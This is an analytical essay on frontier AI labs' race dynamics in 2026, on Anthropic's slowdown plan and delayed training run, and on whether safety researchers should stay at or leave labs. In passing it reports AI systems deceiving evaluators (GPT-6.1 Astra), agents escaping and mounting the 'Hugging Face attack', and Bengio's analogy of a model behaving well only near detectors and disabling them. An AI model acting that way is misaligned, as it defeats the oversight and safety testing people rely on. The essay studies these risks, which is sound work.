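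Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' behaviour, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are far too weak.

Anthropic's actions don't settle the question either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discusses an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's evidence against the company includes its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, its decision to drop its commitment to stop if its safeguards fell short, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei's evidence in its favour includes its support for California's SB 53, its decision to hold back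 its Mythos model for months, its clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these actions required sacrifices, though he thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

Most items on Amodei's list concern what Anthropic gave up, but the calculation above depends on how much Anthropic changed other companies. SB 53, which binds every large developer, is the only item that clearly affects them. Calvin also cites an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei now writes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence while doing less to speed up the field, and it has less reason to insist on being first.

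### The chief executives' calls to slow down

Before the crisis of summer 2026, some chief executives were willing to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

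In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues for action. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a determined group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

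He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways that people can study, so he thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

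Altman agreed about pacing, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also gave his support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

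These replies are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Karnofsky's argument, since the heads of three rivals didn't publicly celebrate a chance to overtake Anthropic. But they gave up almost nothing by agreeing, and Musk's second comment is close to what Karnofsky would have predicted.

Staff contributed to this, though it is hard to say how much. Amodei's essay takes its central phrase from the employees' July statement and links to it. The essay also followed days of pressure from staff at several labs, during which Altman told OpenAI employees at a meeting that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards, according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. Altman also said that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. The exchange in January shows that Amodei and Hassabis already wanted a joint slowdown,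 so employees probably influenced the timing of their leaders' statements more than their leaders' beliefs.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic gave up more in the autumn, when it delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November. The company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the delay gave Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier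 Claude model pretraining to January*.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among its business risks in a filing to investors on 26 October. It kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

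Delaying the theft of Claude's weights could reduce risk elsewhere as well as at Anthropic, because a thief could run the model without safeguards and a rival could use it to catch up. Time spent protecting the weights therefore shifts less risk to other companies than time spent making Claude better behaved.

The delay is weaker as an example to rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint spreads when others can see it, but rivals have only Anthropic's word for this delay. Embedded evaluators could confirm such a delay if the company gave them enough access.

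No public account credits a particular employee or group with the decision. Some of the employees who asked for a slowdown in September may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its most valuable asset from theft.

### What companies would have to limit

Calls to slow down leave open whether companies should delay training, research or public access. The delayed run postponed the start of training. Anthropic has also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab. Musk's suggestion would limit only what the public can use.

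Outsiders can easily check a release date, but Musk's rule wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The waiting rule targets the greater danger, that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow. But it is harder to enforce, because Anthropic exempts alignment and security research and, as Tech Trenches notes, the company itself decides which work qualifies.

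### Competition law and Chinese rivals

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like one. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the *New York Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic feared legal trouble if they agreed between themselves to slow down. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The law has a good purpose here, because a few dominant companies could use a slowdown to protect their profits from newcomers.

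Each company can still slow down alone and publish its reasons in the hope that others will follow. In the White House agreement of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to meet regularly to discuss safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the agreement is voluntary, and its controls and audits don't limit how fast anyone may advance. A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid the legal problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It would also prevent displacement among the companies it covered.

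The proposed slowdown wouldn't cover China. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and both favour restricting China's access to advanced chips to protect that lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. But he reports that neither government welcomed the idea. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

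The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn about the other's failures but doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI. Until they agree on more, the American lead limits how long American companies can safely wait. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, a single 90-day delay to all their work would use up between a quarter and a half of it. Amodei's proposed wait would use up less because it restricts only some uses of a new model, but every model that advanced the frontier would bring another wait.

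## Whether people worried about AI risk should stay or leave

Someone who doubts that her company's caution lowers the total risk may wonder whether to stay. The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice).

Exit and voice can reinforce each other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, provided they believe the threat and want to keep her. But Hirschman noticed that exit can also destroy voice. Nigeria's state railway gave poor service despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to put pressure on its managers, and public money covered the lost revenue.

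A frontier lab that would struggle to replace a researcher has a reason to make concessions to keep her. Once she leaves, that reason is gone, and the colleagues who agreed with her lose an ally. Threatening to leave is therefore often more effective than leaving, though threats stop working if nobody ever carries them out.

Hirschman also explained why people stay too long. A customer who stops using a railway no longer suffers from its poor service, but an employee who leaves an AI lab is still in danger from whatever it builds. Hirschman thought that if members couldn't escape an organisation's harms by leaving, they could find it harder to leave as it became more harmful, because they felt more strongly that they had to stay to prevent the worst. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign over it. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters,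 which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The same could happen to a safety researcher if her colleagues expect her to object at every launch meeting, since they would then learn little about a model from her objection.

### Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026 Bengio wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked them to leave the frontier labs if safety was their priority, though he said he didn't judge those who stayed.

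Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that wants to hire the kind of people he was writing to. Carlsmith published his defence of working at Anthropic in November 2025, just before he started there. Shlegeris works for an outside group whose research does the most good when someone inside a lab adopts it.

Bengio argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. In a November interview with CBS News, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he added that even safety staff are "in some ways" contributing to the danger. He also doubts that current methods will keep working. He compares an AI in training to a driver who is rewarded for arriving early while detectors check for speeding. The driver learns to slow down only near the detectors,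 and a clever one might disable them. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that job applicants who plan to do only safety research at a lab have misunderstood the lab's priorities.

Carlsmith had already answered part of this. He distinguishes capability restraint from "safety progress", learning how to make powerful AI safe, and points out that many plans for a slowdown aim to allow more time for that work. He wouldn't rely entirely on a pause long enough to make the research unnecessary. He also argues that insiders can sometimes promote restraint, because many of the good things he hopes a lab will do, such as supporting regulation, contribute to it.

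Both sides can cite GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests inside OpenAI showed that the model was deceptive, and the company withheld it, which no outside researcher could have arranged. But OpenAI kept working with the same base model, and the test results will help it release a better model. Safety work can therefore speed up a later release, as Bengio fears. That doesn't make safety work harmful overall, because without the tests OpenAI might have released the deceptive model in October.

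Shlegeris thinks the answer depends on how many people at the company already work on safety. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, he says he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks one more person adds far less because so many others will try to put reasonable safeguards in place. He thinks a job there may still suit someone whose research other companies can use.

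Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he prefers its attitude to safety. Other worried people presumably feel the same, so they tend to gather at the company where, if Shlegeris is right, each of them makes the least difference.

Bengio also argues that the chief executives don't behave as if they are free to stop. He sees them as under pressure from shareholders, profits and the race itself, whereas Altman told the UN Security Council, at a meeting where Bengio also spoke, that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio rejects the usual justifications that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and that each company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He also doesn't expect enough regulation to arrive in time.

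The executives have a little more freedom than that. OpenAI had ended an 11-day pause only a week before the letter appeared, and Anthropic later put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so its shareholders can't force them to hurry. But Bengio wants something much longer. If no executive can go much further alone, an insider who wants a long slowdown has to influence governments, and she may do that better from outside, where she can speak freely.

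Bengio writes in the letter that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved was safe. After ChatGPT's release, he could no longer believe it. He suspects that people at the labs are deceiving themselves in the same way, and quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before. Coxon said that his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even though some thought everything might spiral out of control.

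But a person with a motive can still be right, and people outside the labs have motives too. Those who quit want their sacrifice to have mattered, and Bengio wants recruits. Even Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he added that he might go back.

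Finally, Bengio says outside projects need people. LawZero is trying to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, and he had a plan to secure billions more. Since the Hugging Face attack, LawZero has moved towards research that could produce useful results sooner, such as showing that a different training method produces models that don't cheat.

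LawZero couldn't yet hire everybody Bengio is addressing. Paying two hundred researchers $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, before any spending on computing power. Many would have to accept much lower pay, which some would gladly do. A safer training method also reduces the risk only if the companies with the strongest models adopt it or LawZero catches up with them. If LawZero doesn't catch up, somebody inside those companies will have to persuade them to adopt it.

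People worried about AI risk can also work on it outside the labs. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, where he can press every company to be more open. One critic commenting on Carlsmith's post thought he could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith wrote that much of his own uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain how he compared the options.

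The letter is most convincing for people who make AI more capable. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He had no safety project to abandon, so Shlegeris's main reason for staying didn't apply to him.

### How a job can bend judgement

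Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed how much money its staff have at stake. Holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning the holders had already earned it. The remaining $46 billion depended mostly on people staying at the company.

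Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold stock worth more than $1 million, and that about 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra counted only vested stock and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few staff had left and that employees understood what they might give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

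Employees can leave without losing their vested shares, but owning them is still a reason to care about the share price. Anthropic lets staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after its results for 2026, so someone who sells as much as those rules allow keeps at least 55%. If her remaining shares are worth $10 million and a safety decision cuts the price by 10%, she loses $1 million. She may support the decision anyway, but she has a strong reason to look for flaws in the case for it.

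Giving shares away only partly solves the problem. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares for a three-to-one company match, while later hires can pledge up to a quarter for a one-to-one match. An employee who pledges her shares to a malaria charity has less personal wealth at risk, but if Anthropic's share price falls before the charity sells them, it can buy fewer bed nets.

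Nobody has measured how much owning shares biases AI researchers' judgement, but bargaining experiments show how easily a personal stake can bias people. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student negotiated for the injured rider and the other for the driver. When the students learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Both groups read the same evidence, so the first group apparently read it with their own side in mind. A mock lawsuit is very different from a safety review, but the result suggests that people should decide what they think about a lab before they accept its offer.

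Selection can produce agreement even when nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose a hundred equally careful people consider whether working at a lab does good, and only the twenty with the most favourable views join. They will mostly agree with one another, but a newcomer shouldn't treat this as evidence that they are right, because the eighty with less favourable views didn't join. Later resignations remove more of the doubters. Carlsmith had heard people criticise Anthropic for groupthink and for overconfidence about how far it would put safety before commercial success. He planned to judge this for himself after joining.

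There is some evidence that working at a lab doesn't make people complacent about the danger. When Samuel Marks backed Coxon's warning, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported. If he is right, long careers and large shareholdings haven't persuaded senior staff that AI is safe. Any bias is more likely to affect what they think they should do about the danger. For example, someone terrified of superintelligence may still conclude that her own company is the best one to build it, partly because that conclusion suits her.

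Employment also limits what people say. Under terms Carlsmith settled before he joined Anthropic, the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells the communications staff informally what he plans to write about AI. He still expected some informal pressure, and he knew that confidential information and a lack of time would limit his writing. He thinks it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which it no longer uses or enforces.

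Most staff probably have less freedom than Carlsmith negotiated. When Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews with current and former lab employees about the risk of extinction, most of the interviewees had already left. Zvi says that the labs discourage current staff from talking about it, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's post shows that a senior safety lead there can say something very alarming in public and keep his job, but a junior researcher may not want to take that risk. This matters to outsiders because a researcher who talks hopefully about her project on a podcast, without saying that she would prefer the whole industry to stop, gives listeners a false impression of her views.

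Carlsmith took other precautions. He had already published his main views on AI, so others can see whether they change. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left, or if Anthropic's shares and his other AI investments lost value. If he couldn't write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. But he wouldn't promise never to move towards his colleagues' views, since they might be right.

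One commenter thought that the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. His precautions are incomplete because he named few events at the company that would make him resign, so he will have to decide whether to leave after the job may have changed his judgement. He could have added a safeguard with little effort by leaving a written list of such events with a friend outside the company.

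### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. According to Nolan, he thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race to get there first.

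Many of the best-known people who left AI labs with public warnings had worked on safety, but Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and wasn't under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He had seen progress speed up in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The Hugging Face attack had convinced him that control was an urgent problem.

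Jacob Coxon had little evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He had worked there for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His accusation was largely a prediction that a company under pressure to race would start to cut corners. Forlini (2026) complained that he didn't say what anyone should do about the danger, but Coxon told TIME that he wanted the leading companies, at a minimum, to agree not to use their most powerful models to speed up the development of new ones. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also suggested a temporary pause in improving capabilities.

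Coxon's motives were easier to defend than those of most people who leave. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, and he left two months before that, so he gave up his shares and couldn't gain by exaggerating how powerful the company's models were. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV reports that when a Stanford professor pressed him about them, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. His OpenAI shares don't affect whether AI is dangerous, but they give critics an easy way to change the subject.

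Coxon's warning was much harder to dismiss because Hubinger and Marks, colleagues who had stayed, backed it almost at once. At OpenAI, the safety researcher Marcus Williams put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. The episode shows how people who leave and people who stay can reinforce each other. Coxon could speak freely because he had resigned, and Hubinger's support carried weight because he still led a safety team at the company Coxon had left.

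The post had more than 170 million views about a week later. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Figures from the pollster David Shor, which Zvi quotes, show that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

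Politicians reacted quickly but changed little. House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a planned recess to pass AI regulations, but the House later began a seven-week recess. The Republican senator John Kennedy proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said industries could regulate themselves.

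Four days after the resignation, Amodei and Altman both called for a slowdown and promised to admit embedded evaluators. By the end of the month, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed slowing down, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

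The summer's incidents could explain both Coxon's resignation and what the companies did next, so he may not deserve all the credit. He and Amodei both cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for acting. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, before Coxon left, and more than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July statement about pacing AI. OpenAI's September pause followed another escape by one of its agents, and it withheld Astra after the model did badly in tests. The incidents had probably also made the public more willing to listen. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

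Coxon still deserves some credit, given the timing. OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack seven weeks before he resigned, yet public attention rose most sharply after his post. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown then added to that attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). He probably turned existing alarm into a national argument and led some executives to say sooner what they were already inclined to say. There is much less evidence that he changed what any company did with a model. Coxon said in November that the labs only "give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. If he is right, the threat of resignations is already influencing the companies, but mainly in what they say.

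### What other departures changed

Seven months before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a similar warning, but it had far less effect. According to Understanding AI, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks, and that he felt he couldn't act with enough integrity at the company. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy that month.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that Sharma left before the summer's incidents. But Coxon's post was also easier for journalists to turn into a headline, because he wrote about one danger, said when it might arrive and accused two companies by name.

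David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned a few weeks after Coxon and offered a clearer alternative. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). By November OpenAI required safety reviews before staff or customers could use a new model, a step in the direction he wanted. But the company had published its proposals for safety cases before news of his resignation broke, so he can't take much credit for them.

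Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 had a clearer result. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms after journalists reported on them. The demand to drop them was specific, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had met it, and the company gave up little by meeting it.

Kokotajlo has probably had more influence through what he did next. He started the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. Coxon told TIME that the project had inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work. When Coxon's post spread, Kokotajlo was ready to explain to reporters how an AI takeover could happen. He told NPR (*Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, 2026) that people couldn't recover from a loss of control once AI systems had enough power over things like data centres,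 factories and weapons. He could hardly have said this so freely as an OpenAI employee.

The departures with the largest effect were those of the OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021. They took their skills with them, so their exit moved capability research to another company without stopping it. TIME, in a profile of Ilya Sutskever, describes his new company, Safe Superintelligence, as at least the third founded by insiders who believed they could build superintelligence more safely than their competitors. The race to build superintelligence has sped up after each founding.

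In most industries, people who leave for a competitor push their old employer to improve. But in AI, competition is part of the danger, so someone who leaves to start a new lab can add to the total risk even if that lab is better than the old one. People still disagree about whether Anthropic has added to the risk. Former insiders who go to an evaluator, a government or a university don't create this problem.

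### The last safety researcher in a careless company

Suppose a careless company has one safety researcher left. In the earlier illustration, someone in her position lowered the world's risk by 0.13 percentage points, or by 0.03 points after subtracting the harm she might do by helping the company. On those figures, she should leave for any outside job where she would lower the risk by more than 0.03 points.

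Shlegeris's advice to stay is weaker here because one person can't do the work of ten. She can't review thousands of agents' records alone, and nobody can cover for her when she is ill or asleep. She may also be miserable, and she will win fewer arguments if she is exhausted. But she can notice things that nobody else is looking for. If nobody else at OpenAI had understood what the agents' message board meant, one person who did could have been worth more than her average effect suggests.

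A public resignation would also end any undeserved trust the company gained from her working there. But she can do this only once, and afterwards she will learn nothing new about what the company is building.

It makes sense for her to stay while she can see the most dangerous projects and keep at least one useful safeguard running. If managers shut her out of those projects or turn the safeguard off, she loses most of her reason for staying. She should write down these conditions while things are still going fairly well. Otherwise she may fall into the trap Hirschman described, in which each new failure by the company seems to show that it needs her more. Before she goes, she can report any specific danger to the authorities she is legally allowed to tell, and leave her tools with someone who might use them.

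### If they all left at once

When everyone leaves together, the companies lose much more, but the effect on the public is also much larger. Suppose that one company's risk is 10% with its safety staff and would be 13% without them, while the risk from all the others stays at 30%. If the staff left, the world's total risk would rise from 37% to 39.1%. Suppose also that their departure could shock the government into passing a law that cut every company's risk by a third. The total would then fall to about 26.9%. Leaving would reduce the risk on average if it had more than a 17% chance of producing a law that wouldn't otherwise have passed.

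If safety staff left every lab, the risk from the other companies would rise too. If it rose from 30% to 36%, the total risk without a law would be 44.3%, and the departures would reduce the total risk only if they had a better than even chance of producing the law. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the effect of a mass resignation depends on how governments respond.

Events in autumn 2026 give little reason to expect a chance that high. Coxon's resignation reached an enormous audience, but Congress passed no law in the following weeks. Hundreds of researchers leaving together would be a much bigger event, but companies could reduce its effect. They employ many people who train models to follow instructions and who wouldn't resign over extinction risk. Those people's work looks a lot like alignment research to a busy politician, so a company could say its safety effort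 was continuing.

If, as Bengio argues, safety staff help companies get models ready for customers, their leaving would delay some releases, and the risk might not rise as much as in the example. The delay would be much longer if the researchers who build capabilities left too. But those researchers are less likely to leave because they tend to worry less about the risk, just as the least demanding customers stayed with the Nigerian railway.

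A joint threat would probably achieve more than a joint departure. Staff at several labs could say they would resign on a certain date unless their companies met a specific demand, such as giving embedded evaluators the access they had been promised. If the companies agreed, the safety teams would still be there to make sure they followed through. The threat is also more believable than it used to be, because many Anthropic employees now have enough money to live without a salary and wouldn't need a job at a competitor. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to move to Microsoft, without having to leave.
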